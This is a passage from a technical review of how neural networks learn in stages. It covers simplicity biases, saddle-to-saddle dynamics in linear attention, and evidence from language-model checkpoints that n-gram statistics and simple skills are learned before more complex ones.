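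The theorem also depends on keeping $w$ at a fixed length. Without this constraint, $w$ can shrink to zero for many activations, including the one that would give the best possible denoiser, and the neuron then learns nothing. Training the single neuron with Adam did not help. Networks with 100 hidden units found $v$ with both Adam and plain SGD.

### How this differs from spectral bias

Spectral bias concerns how quickly the network's output varies as the input changes, while distributional simplicity bias concerns which statistics of the inputs the network uses. The frequency in spectral bias is unrelated to fine detail in an image. For example, adding a faint checkerboard to every image in one class creates a pattern as fine as the pixels allow, but the pattern appears in the class mean, so a linear function can detect it.

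The order of a statistic can match the degree of a function. If the inputs are uniformly random bits and the classes are equally common, the difference between the classes in the average of $x_1x_2x_3$, a third-order statistic, is exactly twice the label's Fourier coefficient for that degree-3 parity.

Ordering by frequency and ordering by statistics differ when the inputs have structure of their own, as in the task with two rectangles. All the classifiers in that table have a straight boundary. For weight vectors of equal length, they differ only by a rotation, which leaves the frequencies of the function unchanged. Frequency therefore cannot explain why the neuron learns them in order of the statistics they require. The same example shows that the early linear stage observed by Nakkiran and colleagues can include two statistical stages, since a linear classifier can use means alone or means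 and covariances. Nakkiran and colleagues had left open which measure of complexity SGD increases during training.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, also conclude that neither bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other. They suggest that networks may really favour patterns that occur unusually often, and that natural data happen to contain many low-order and low-frequency ones. They cite OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, as an unexplained case. It appears to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions are close to the best flattened versions of its final ones. It is unclear which theory of simplicity bias, if any, would have predicted this.

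## Simplified attention: heads and ranks added one at a time

None of the solvable models so far includes attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens (the pieces of its input sequence). An attention layer has several heads. Each head scores pairs of tokens using two sets of weights, the keys and the queries, and uses the scores to form weighted averages of the tokens. A third set, the values, determines what the head passes on. Normally the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention omits softmax, which makes its training equations tractable.

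Zhang, Saxe and Latham measure a function's simplicity by the number of units it needs, and they count an attention head as one kind of unit. A function that needs few units has low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network and few heads in an attention model.

### A narrow network inside a wide one

The output of a layer can be written as a sum over units, $\sum_i \phi(x;u_i)\,v_i$, where $u_i$ are the input weights of unit $i$ and $v_i$ its output weights. A network with one unit can reach a fixed point, where the gradient is zero, even though the fit is poor. If we then add a second unit with the same input weights and split the output weight between the two, 30% to one and 70% to the other, the function stays the same. The gradient for each output weight is also unchanged, and the gradient for each set of input weights is 0.3 or 0.7 times its old value. All of these gradients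 are zero, so the wider network has a fixed point at the same function. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero usually has the same result.

A wide network therefore contains the fixed points of every narrower one. Most of them become saddle points, because changing the extra units can lower the loss. Some remain local minima, and the ReLU network with three training points got stuck at one of these.

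ReLU units can also be scaled copies of each other, and linear units can be any combination of each other. These possibilities matter because the saddles that training visited in Zhang, Saxe and Latham's simulations involved scaled copies, combinations or zero units, rather than exact copies alone.

Paths connect these saddles. Under gradient flow, equal units stay equal, as in Saad and Solla's network, and a unit at zero stays at zero. Such relations define invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves and on which the wide network acts as a narrower one. If a single zero unit starts to grow, the network takes one step from saddle to saddle, acting as if it had one more unit until it settles at a fixed point for that width.

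These results hold for any training data and any network depth, but they show only that the saddles and paths exist. Whether training follows the paths depends on how the weights grow near each saddle.

### Two ways to separate the stages

In a two-layer linear network, small weights grow exponentially along each mode, at a rate equal to the mode strength. If one unit starts at 0.01 along the strongest mode and another at 0.008, the second stays at 80% of the first while both are small. Each unit's components along the weaker modes grow more slowly, so all units soon point along the strongest mode and together act as a single unit.

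A head in linear attention multiplies its key weights by its query weights, so its output is quadratic in them. The simplest equation with the same kind of growth is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}.$$

Here a larger unit grows at a higher percentage rate, so small initial differences become large. The table shows the size of the smaller unit when the larger one reaches 1.

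| Starting sizes | $dv/dt = v$ | $dv/dt = v^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 and 0.0008 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

With quadratic growth, one head becomes large while the others stay near zero, even if the data favour no direction. The heads' random initial sizes separate the stages in linear attention, whereas the data separate them in linear networks. The final version of the paper adds that stages set by the data produce low-rank weights, while stages set by the initial sizes produce sparse weights, with a few large units and the rest near zero.

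### Width, equal strengths and large starts

Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested this account on linear networks and linear attention trained on data with three modes.

Adding hidden units to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, but adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus. With more heads, the largest random starting sizes lie closer together, so those heads take off closer together in time. For example, if the starting sizes were evenly spaced between 0 and 0.01 and each head grew according to $dv/dt = v^2$, the two largest of 4 heads would take off at $t = 125$ and $t = 167$, and the two largest of 25 heads at $t = 104$ and $t = 108$.

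When all three modes had the same strength, the linear network kept only its first plateau and then learned the modes together. In linear attention, the plateaus became shorter but did not disappear.

Linear networks that start from large weights of low rank can learn without a plateau if that rank is enough for the task. When the rank was too low, apart from a small random perturbation, the loss still fell exponentially at first but later went through plateaus and sudden drops. Learning in stages therefore requires a start near weights that make the network act like a narrower one than the task needs, and these weights need not be near zero. Large weights drawn independently at random are almost never near such weights, which is why larger random starts weaken the stages.

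The analysis of growth near the saddles covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic for the later saddles. Deeper networks also went through stages in simulations. For these, Zhang, Saxe and Latham conjecture that the type of separation in each layer depends on whether a unit's output is linear or quadratic in that unit's own weights.

Networks of tanh units probably do not generally follow the pattern. A tanh unit is almost linear near zero, so the units first line up in one direction, as in a linear network. But doubling a tanh unit's input weights does not double its output, so aligned units of different sizes are not equivalent to a single unit. Training therefore has no tendency to approach the one-unit saddle. Saad and Solla's network of similar S-shaped units still had a long plateau because its units became nearly equal, and equal units act as one under any activation function.

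### Linear regression inside a prompt

Linear attention can be analysed in more detail on a task that requires in-context learning, where a model uses examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of $N$ pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ followed by a query $x_q$. In each pair, $y_n = w\cdot x_n$, with a new random $w$ for each sequence, so the model has to estimate $w$ from the pairs and apply it to the query.

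In the simplest version, each head has one key vector $k$, one query vector $q$ and one value weight $v$. Some weights that the task does not need start at zero and stay there. The model's prediction is then

$$\hat y = \sum_{\text{heads}} v\,(\beta\cdot k)(q\cdot x_q), \qquad \beta = \frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n .$$

The vector $\beta$ summarises the examples in the prompt. The head multiplies the component of $\beta$ along its key vector by the component of $x_q$ along its query vector.

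From a small start, a growing head lines up with an eigenvector of the input covariance, and its three sets of weights have equal length. If the input variance along that eigenvector is $\lambda$ and the total variance is $T$, the remaining equation is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2 - c\,\lambda^3v^5, \qquad c = 1 + \frac{1 + T/\lambda}{N}.$$

While $v$ is small, the first term dominates, and a head that starts at $v_0$ needs a time of about $1/(\lambda^2v_0)$ to become large. The data therefore determine which direction the model learns next (the one with the largest remaining variance), and the random starting sizes help determine which head learns it and how long that takes.

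In one experiment, the inputs had four dimensions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt contained 31 pairs. The formulas give these values, with the waiting times calculated assuming equal starting sizes.

| Directions learned | Loss on the plateau | Wait for the next direction, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 16 |
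| 4 | 0.14 | – |

Across six random starts, the loss paused close to these levels, and the later plateaus lasted longer. The fixed points of the training equations correspond to 16 different functions, one for each subset of the four directions, but training from small initial weights visited only the five in the table. The final loss is above zero because 31 pairs determine the input covariance only approximately.

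On each plateau, the model performs principal component regression, which means it estimates $w$ along the directions with the highest variance and ignores the others. Adding more examples to the prompt does not help with the ignored directions, because no head uses them yet.

Real attention heads have several key and query vectors that share value weights. With eight input dimensions and one key-query pair per head, Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw plateaus at eight loss levels. With two pairs per head they saw clear plateaus at only four levels, and with four pairs at only two. Once the shared value weight has grown, the other pairs in the same head learn faster. Transformers usually have as many key-query pairs in total as input dimensions, which in this model would give one clear plateau per head.

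When the researchers put the softmax back, the loss still fell in several drops separated by slow phases. But one difference between linear and softmax attention is not visible in this task. When the keys and queries are zero, a linear head outputs zero, while a softmax head averages all tokens equally, so its value weights could start learning on their own. In this task, that average is uncorrelated with the answer, so training the value weights alone doesn't help.

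Other models do show such a head start. In the *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analysis, weights outside the key-query block first become nearly rank one, while the keys and queries stay close to their small starting size. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that the keys and queries stay small until they pass a critical scale, after which their matrices collapse to low rank. A transformer may therefore learn what it can from fixed averages before it learns where to attend.

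### Merging keys and queries removes the stages

Many theoretical papers replace the product of the key and query matrices with a single matrix $U$. With enough heads, this does not change which functions linear attention can express, but it changes how the model learns them.

| Trained weights in each head | Contribution to the prediction | Loss from a small start |
|---|---|---|
| $U$ only | $\beta\cdot Ux_q$ | Smooth decay, no plateau |
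| $U$ and $v$ | $v\,(\beta\cdot Ux_q)$ | One plateau, one sudden drop |
| $k$, $q$ and $v$ | $v\,(\beta\cdot k)(q\cdot x_q)$ | One plateau for each direction |

In the first row, the prediction is linear in the trained weights, so training is ordinary linear regression. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses this version, with the value matrix fixed to the identity. In the second row, the model is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are all products of one component of $\beta$ and one component of $x_q$. This network has one output and therefore one mode. One head can express the full solution, so training has no narrower network to pause at.

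In the second row, the model learns gradually instead of in stages, but it still fits low-variance directions later. According to the equations, $U$ grows in proportion to the square of the input covariance during the escape from zero, whereas the final $U$ is close to the inverse of the covariance. For variances 0.4 and 0.1, the early weights therefore favour the high-variance direction by 16 to 1, and the final weights favour the low-variance direction by about 4 to 1 when prompts are long.

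*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) reports similar training curves for merged and separate weights when training sequences are scarce, although the separate version eventually generalised better. This need not conflict with the earlier result on merging, because the paper's equations have no trained value weights and stages would be clear only if the weights started small.

The form of the starting weights can also simplify the dynamics. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) initializes the key and query matrices as small multiples of the identity, so training only rescales features along fixed principal directions. This makes the equations solvable by removing the phase in which the weights align with these directions, as aligned starts do for linear networks.

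The optimiser also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows by derivation that an idealised form of the Muon optimiser learns all heads at the same time. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) works out the equations for early training with another optimiser, SAM.

### Order during training is not order within a prompt

A model that learns from its prompt learns in two ways. Training changes its weights over many sequences, and the trained model then updates its predictions as it reads the examples in one sequence. The stages of linear attention occur during training, and we can infer little from them about what happens within a prompt.

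Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared the two processes directly. His meta-learner was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. He trained it on 80 million short episodes, each with 20 examples of a new linear map. He then froze the weights, gave the LSTM examples of a new map, and measured after each one how well its predictions captured each of the map's singular-vector pairs. For comparison, he trained an ordinary two-layer linear network on a single map.

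| | Ordinary network | Meta-learner within an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 50 times weaker | 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| Fifth frequency compared with the first | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |

The second row comes from a similar experiment on sums of five sine waves, with a six-layer ReLU network as the ordinary learner. In both experiments, the meta-learner learned nearly all components together. An LSTM trained on a single linear map learned the strong modes first, as usual, so the architecture was not the reason.

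The best possible statistical method also learns all modes together. Suppose the map has five inputs, the noise is negligible, and the learner has seen two random examples. These show how the map acts on a two-dimensional subspace of the input space, so the best estimate contains, on average, two fifths of every mode, whether strong or weak. An ordinary network learns strong modes first because of how gradient descent changes its weights, not because the examples contain more information about those modes.

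Fully trained linear attention behaves similarly. In the model with four variances, its average prediction contains 90% of the effect of $w$ along the direction with variance 0.4 and 74% along the one with variance 0.1. Adding examples to the prompt reduces the random error but doesn't change these shares.

What the meta-learner can learn depends on its training. Rabinowitz found that it increasingly underestimated modes stronger than nearly all those in its training episodes. When it had trained only on functions made of frequencies three to five, it did not fit other frequencies at all.

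Rabinowitz also measured how the meta-learner's ability to learn within an episode developed during training. For sine waves, it could handle low frequencies first, as spectral bias would suggest. For linear maps, it could handle weak modes before strong ones, the reverse of an ordinary network. This does not contradict the order in linear attention, which concerns the variance of the inputs, because Rabinowitz's inputs had equal variance in every direction and his modes differed in the strength of the target. But the order derived for learning one map cannot be assumed to hold for a model that learns how to learn maps.

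### Gradual rank increase

Linear attention on a regression task is far from a full transformer. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* proves a result for models with softmax attention, several layers and feedforward blocks, but only when the matrices in each attention head are diagonal and no other weights are trained.

Each diagonal entry of the key matrix then matters only through its product with the matching entry of the query matrix. The same holds for the value matrix and the output matrix, which maps the head's result back into the main stream of the network. If $a$ and $b$ are two such matching entries, gradient flow gives

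$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,g, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,g,$$

where $g$ is the rate at which the loss would fall if the product $ab$ increased. These are the equations of the two-weight network $abx$, except that $g$ can depend on every other weight in the transformer. Near a saddle, $g$ is almost constant, so the pairs race each other as the coefficients of a diagonal linear network do. From a start of size $\alpha$, the pair with the largest $|g|$ becomes large first, after a time of about $\ln(1/\alpha)/|g|$. Training then moves quickly to the next stationary point, where a new race begins. At each stage, the rank of at most one product matrix, key-query or value-output, increases, and by no more than one.

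The equations also imply that the first entries to grow must belong to a value-output pair. A head's attention pattern affects the output only through its value and output matrices, so while these are near zero, $g$ is zero for every key-query pair. This order agrees with *Focus and Dilution*, where keys and queries grow late.

The proof assumes that no two pairs become large at the same moment and that each stage ends at a strict minimum for the weights active at that point. The researchers checked these assumptions in simulations of a single diagonal head. The theorem excludes ReLU units because they are not smooth. It also excludes losses such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modelling, unless a penalty keeps the weights finite. Because diagonal matrices cannot mix coordinates, rank in this model is just the number of active coordinates.

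The 2023 experiments had none of these restrictions. They used full matrices, cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser to train vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on text from Wikipedia. At ordinary starting scales, the initial matrices already have high rank, so the experiments measured the stable rank of the change from the initial weights. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Five equal singular values give a stable rank of 5, while values of 3, 1 and 1 give about 1.2.

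In both kinds of model, the stable rank of the change increased gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. The increase was clearest on ImageNet and small on CIFAR-10. Runs with plain SGD looked similar.

A gradual increase in the rank of the weight change is weak evidence for saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because it also occurs in a single linear layer. If two input directions have variances 1 and 0.1 and equally large targets, the stable rank of the weight change rises from 1.01 to 2 without any plateau in the loss. Varying the scale of the initial weights is a better test. When the researchers shrank the initial weights of a six-layer vision transformer, the weight change after training had a lower rank and the components appeared more clearly one after another, as the theory predicts. These measurements describe the weights and don't show that the functions computed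 early in training were simpler.

### Low-sensitivity functions

Research on transformers and bit strings measures the simplicity of the function itself by its average sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. The following values are for strings of 51 bits.

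| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| The value of one bit | 1 |
| Parity of three bits | 3 |
| Majority of all 51 bits | 5.7 |
| Parity of all 51 bits | 51 |

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared the sensitivity of functions computed by transformers and LSTMs. Transformers with random weights tended to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs with random weights. During training, both architectures learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers ended at less sensitive ones. On functions that depend on only a few input bits, transformers also generalised well even when some labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted. The researchers therefore found a bias toward low sensitivity both before training (a stationary bias) and during it (a dynamical bias).

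Sensitivity is closely related to degree. If the output is 1 or −1, the average sensitivity is

$$\sum_S |S|\,c_S^2 ,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of bits, $|S|$ is the number of bits in the set, and $c_S$ is the function's coefficient on the parity of that set. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so a function has low sensitivity if most of its weight lies on parities of few bits. A kernel with larger eigenvalues for smaller parities therefore learns the low-sensitivity part of a target first. Vasudeva and colleagues use this connection to derive the bias from the neural tangent kernel of a simplified transformer.

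As in other fixed-kernel results, low sensitivity alone does not make a function easy to learn. The three-bit parity has low sensitivity, but a fixed kernel needed tens of thousands of examples to learn it.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain the bias through the loss landscape instead. They prove that transformers whose output is sensitive to many input positions are isolated points in weight space, so small changes to the weights destroy the function. This is plausible because attention averages over positions. If bits are written as 1 or −1, flipping one of 51 bits changes their unweighted average by only about 0.04. To compute the parity of all 51, later layers would have to reverse the output each time the average changes by that amount, which requires finely tuned weights. This explains why training seldom finds such functions and why solutions that work at one input length often fail at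 another. It does not predict when during training a transformer will learn a function of moderate sensitivity.

The bias of a transformer also depends on its non-linear components. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the softmax and the activation function of a small GPT-2-style model with curves fitted to a particular task. They froze the curves and trained new models from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, these models learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers with carefully tuned learning rates. Most of the gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the modified models did worse than the standard one. On English text and computer code, the improvements were smaller but transferred much better between datasets.

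## What trained transformers learn first

Nobody can solve the training equations of a full transformer trained on text, but researchers can test copies of its weights saved during training, called checkpoints, and compare the order in which abilities appear with the orders derived for simpler models. The largest model in these tests has 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models now in use. Most of the tests concern low-order statistics, which for text describe short runs of words.

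### Word counts as moments

An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. A unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency. A bigram model uses how often the token follows the previous one, and a trigram model uses how often it follows the previous two.

Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies in text are the same kind of statistic as means and covariances in images. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 in the entry for every other token in the vocabulary. In sequences of two tokens, let $a$ be the entry for "the" in the first position and $b$ the entry for "dog" in the second. The average of $a$ is the share of sequences that start with "the", which is a unigram frequency. The average of $ab$ is the share that are "the dog", which is a bigram frequency. In longer sequences, averaging the product of three entries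 from consecutive positions gives a trigram frequency, and using separated positions gives the frequency of a pattern with gaps.

A transformer first converts each one-hot vector into an embedding, a shorter vector of learned numbers. This conversion is linear, so any average of a product of $k$ embedding entries is a weighted sum of averages of products of $k$ one-hot entries. If two collections of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to length $k$, including n-grams with gaps, their embeddings have the same moments up to order $k$. If the distributional simplicity bias found in image classifiers also holds for language models, they should therefore use unigram frequencies first, then bigrams, then longer patterns.

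Belrose and colleagues also give an informal reason to expect this order, though it does not predict learning times. If we expand the average loss around the average input, the term of order $k$ is a moment of order $k$ times a $k$th derivative of the loss, divided by $k!$. Unless the derivatives are very large, the high-order terms are therefore tiny at first and become important only as the network adapts to the data.

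### Pythia on artificial text

Belrose and colleagues tested the prediction in 2024 on Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They built unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training text, generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from each, and measured the loss of successive checkpoints on these sequences.

Suppose a toy language has two tokens, A and B, that strictly alternate in real text. Unigram samples draw each token independently according to its frequency. A model that has learned only the frequencies gives each token a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit per token on both real text and unigram samples. A model that predicts the alternation with 90% probability has a loss of 0.15 bits per token on real text but 1.74 bits on unigram samples, where half the tokens break the pattern. The loss on unigram samples therefore falls while a model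 learns the frequencies and rises once it uses the order of the tokens.

Pythia's loss followed this course on both kinds of sample. It reached its low point between steps 64 and 256, on the unigram samples first, and then rose until about step 1,000, all within the first 1% of the 143,000-step run. The random seed made very little difference. Belrose and colleagues also retrained the two smallest models with a warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate gradually increases, of 14,300 steps, and found no consistent effect on the shape of the loss curve.

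Later the loss on both kinds of sample fell again, for a different reason. The late checkpoints of the largest model predicted tokens better towards the end of a sample than near its start, so they were apparently estimating the sample's statistics from its earlier tokens. A low loss on bigram samples late in training therefore doesn't show that the model has returned to bigram predictions.

The results support the first two steps of the statistical order better than the later ones. On samples from trigram and 4-gram models, the loss never rose, although the trigram loss flattened at about the time the unigram and bigram losses were rising. The samples also covered only patterns of adjacent tokens, while the theorem includes patterns with gaps.

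### The same phases without attention

A year later, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended the comparison to other kinds of network in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints on over 110,000 tokens of English. The checkpoints came from transformers and from Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry a running memory through the text instead of using standard attention. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and each had trained on one of two text collections.

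In all of the models, the predicted word probabilities overfitted to n-gram probabilities, following them more closely than real text warrants, and the n-grams grew longer as training went on. Mamba and RWKV passed through the same phases, so the order of these phases can't depend on softmax attention. A derivation that applies only to attention heads is therefore at best part of the explanation.

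Michaelov and colleagues could also explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behaviour with three quantities: the word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. This figure is for ordinary English, where common words and familiar phrases make up much of the text. A model's predictions could therefore match these quantities closely overall and still differ from them on rarer words that depend on reasoning or distant context.

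### What happens to the bigrams later

A rising loss on bigram samples could mean that the model has lost its bigram knowledge or added to it. To find out which, Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, froze a trained model and searched for a small subset of its weights that would still make bigram predictions with all the others set to zero. The search kept the embeddings intact and penalised large subsets.

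In Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters, a subnetwork of about 10 million weights was enough to approximate a bigram model, regardless of the full model's size. The approximation was judged by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that actually occurs. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the best subnetwork's surprisals had a correlation of 0.987 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.632 for the full network's. Most of the subnetwork's weights were in feedforward layers, especially the first.

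A search of this kind can succeed even in an untrained network, particularly one given trained embeddings, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that training built the subnetwork. Removing the subnetwork provides better evidence. The trained model's predictions became drastically worse without these weights, which can be fewer than 0.2% of the total.

The model therefore keeps using its bigram predictions while later learning builds on them, just as a linear network usually keeps using a mode it has learned. The predictions do change somewhat. In the billion-parameter model, the 500,000-weight subnetwork's correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for more refined predictions. The bigram subnetwork also persisted in their 160-million-parameter model, although Belrose and colleagues had speculated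 that small models forget their early n-gram statistics.

The subnetwork performed best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. The model was therefore still improving its bigram predictions while it was learning longer patterns. Two-layer linear networks with ordinary starting weights show the same overlap, which would not occur if training passed through a sharp sequence of saddles.

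Bigram prediction needs only the current token, so a transformer can learn it before its attention has learned which tokens to attend to. This fits the derivations in which keys and queries start to grow late. But a bigram subnetwork would make little use of keys and queries no matter when the model learned it, so the subnetwork's location isn't evidence of when they start to grow.

### Text with limited interactions

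N-gram counts become unreliable for long patterns because most long patterns are rare. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) avoided counting by generating copies of a text collection from models that can represent interactions between tokens only up to a chosen order.

A second-order interaction is the effect of one context token on a missing token, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A third-order interaction is the joint effect of two context tokens on the missing token, as when "not" reverses the effect of "happy". The tokens need not be adjacent.

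The models that generate the copies use factored attention, in which the attention weights depend on the positions of the tokens but not on the tokens themselves. For a missing token at position $i$, one layer gives the candidate $t$ the score

$$\sum_{j\neq i} A_{ij}\,V_{t,s_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $A$ and $V$ are learned. Each context token adds its own term, so one layer can represent only interactions of order two. Deeper versions square the values between layers, which multiplies the contributions of different tokens, and use skip connections to keep the lower orders. With $n$ layers there are $n-1$ squarings, so the score can contain products of up to $2^{n-1}$ context tokens. Including the missing token, the highest order is $2^{n-1}+1$, which is 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.

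Rende and colleagues first trained factored attention on artificial sequences whose tokens interacted directly only in groups of four. The loss of a three-layer model plateaued at the level of the best order-two approximation, then at that of the best order-three approximation, before falling to the lowest possible value. The third layer's weights changed first, then the second layer's, then the first layer's.

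A simplified two-layer version, in which the tokens are single numbers, explains this sequence. While the first layer's weights are zero, they receive no gradient, but the last layer can learn order-two effects through the skip connection. If the first layer then has a small size $\epsilon$, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\epsilon}{dt} = g\,\epsilon .$$

Up to a constant, $g$ is the last layer's weight times the correlation between the remaining error and a product of two context tokens. The first layer can therefore grow exponentially if pairs of tokens explain some of the error that single tokens don't. In that case, the point where only the last layer has learned is a saddle, and training escapes it the way a two-layer linear network escapes the saddle at zero weights. Among studies of transformers on text, this one comes closest to deriving a saddle-to-saddle sequence, but the derivation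 covers factored attention, not the transformers in the language experiments.

For those experiments, Rende and colleagues trained a transformer with four attention blocks on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model learned to fill in missing tokens from the context on both sides, like BERT, an early language model. They tested it on the copies throughout training. The loss was nearly the same on every copy until about epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), so until then the model's accuracy came from low-order interactions. The loss on the low-order copies levelled off after about 60 epochs, while the loss on the highest-order copy kept falling.

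The same model showed a finer sequence on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Its loss on the order-three copy hardly changed after 10,000 to 30,000 steps, and its loss on the order-nine copy levelled off after about 30,000. On the order-33 copy, the loss was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. A two-layer model that predicted the next token, as most current language models do, gave a similar result, with its loss on low-order copies levelling off within 500 steps. Its overall loss fell smoothly in a single drop, so the learning sequence was similar even without the plateaus seen in the artificial task.

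These models are very small and trained on the same data dozens of times, whereas Nikolaou's language models, described below, saw each example only once. Repetition lets a network memorise particular sentences, which could contribute to the late gains. The copies are also imperfect. For TinyStories, Rende and colleagues started from 620 real passages and repeatedly replaced tokens with samples from the factored model. Traces of the originals may survive, although the test loss was similar after 20 and 70 rounds.

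### Where in the kernel's spectrum learning takes place

The n-gram tests concern statistics of the data, whereas kernel theory predicts that a network learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first. Computing the neural tangent kernel of a language model usually takes too much computation. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure which eigenvalues are driving learning without computing the kernel.

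Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of the empirical NTK at some moment, and let $g_k$ be the component of the error along the corresponding eigenvector. (For losses other than squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs takes the place of the error.) Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $\sum_k\lambda_kg_k^2$. Nikolaou and colleagues divide this by the total size of the kernel and of the error to get the spectral position,

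$$\chi = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,g_k^2}{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)\left(\sum_k g_k^2\right)} .$$

The spectral position is the average eigenvalue, weighted by how much of the error lies along each eigenvector, divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. It can be computed from ordinary gradients, because the numerator of the weighted average is the squared length of the loss gradient and the sum of the eigenvalues is the sum of the squared gradients of the outputs. Measuring it throughout training less than doubled the computation.

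If a fixed kernel has two eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.1, and the initial errors along both eigenvectors are equal, the spectral position starts at 0.5. When the error for the 0.9 eigenvalue has shrunk to a tenth of its initial size, the error for the 0.1 eigenvalue is still at 77%, and the spectral position is 0.11. It then approaches 0.1, because nearly all the remaining error lies along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue.

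Nikolaou and colleagues trained language models with the Llama 2 architecture on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models but kept falling to lower values in larger ones. The researchers conclude that larger models reach a lower loss because they can learn from weaker parts of the spectrum. The same pattern appeared when models predicted the next pixel of an image.

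Larger models still reached lower values when Nikolaou and colleagues scaled the starting weights and learning rates to keep feature learning equally strong at every width. This suggests that the lower values don't arise simply because larger models learn features at a different rate, but the check covered only image classifiers.

These results match the learning order that kernel theory predicts, but they do not support a fixed kernel. The sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, which would stay constant if the kernel were fixed, grew in the fully trained models. This growth offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position and helped learning continue. When all layers except the last were frozen, so that the kernel could not change, learning stalled at a higher spectral position with random features than with features from a trained model. A fixed kernel can therefore reach the weak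 parts of the spectrum more easily if earlier training has shaped it.

*The Global Empirical NTK* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why the kernel changes. It studies a larger kernel that describes how a gradient step alters all the activity inside a network, including its outputs. One factor of this larger kernel consists of the similarities between the network's current activations, so the kernel generally changes when the activations change. The researchers checked their formula for the kernel on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, but they did not measure the order of learning in those models.

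A changing kernel makes the fall in spectral position harder to interpret. If a kernel has $N$ equal eigenvalues, the spectral position is $1/N$ wherever the error lies. The spectral position can therefore fall because the error moves to smaller eigenvalues, as the theory predicts, or because the eigenvalues become more even. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the sum of the eigenvalues grows too little to explain the fall, but the eigenvalues could still have become more even. They also use the kernel of plain gradient descent, whereas the models trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient and so follows a different kernel.

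### Skills and combinations of skills

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether recognisable skills, and not only short word patterns and kernel eigenfunctions, appear in a fixed order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running", and 38 tasks that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models came from four families trained on different data, and one model was trained mainly on computer code.

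Liu and colleagues ranked skills by when they emerged, which they defined as the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying and simple questions about which word a pronoun refers to came early. Changes of capitalisation and word form came next, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally most of the harder combinations.

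The agreement dropped sharply when the threshold was a share of each model's own best accuracy on the task. Liu and colleagues argue that a weak model can pass such a threshold without being able to do the task, which is a fair reason to prefer the fixed one. But agreement under the fixed threshold partly reflects how hard the tasks are, because Liu and colleagues placed all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its ranking. Two models that fail the same hard tasks will therefore agree more closely, whatever order they learned the rest in.

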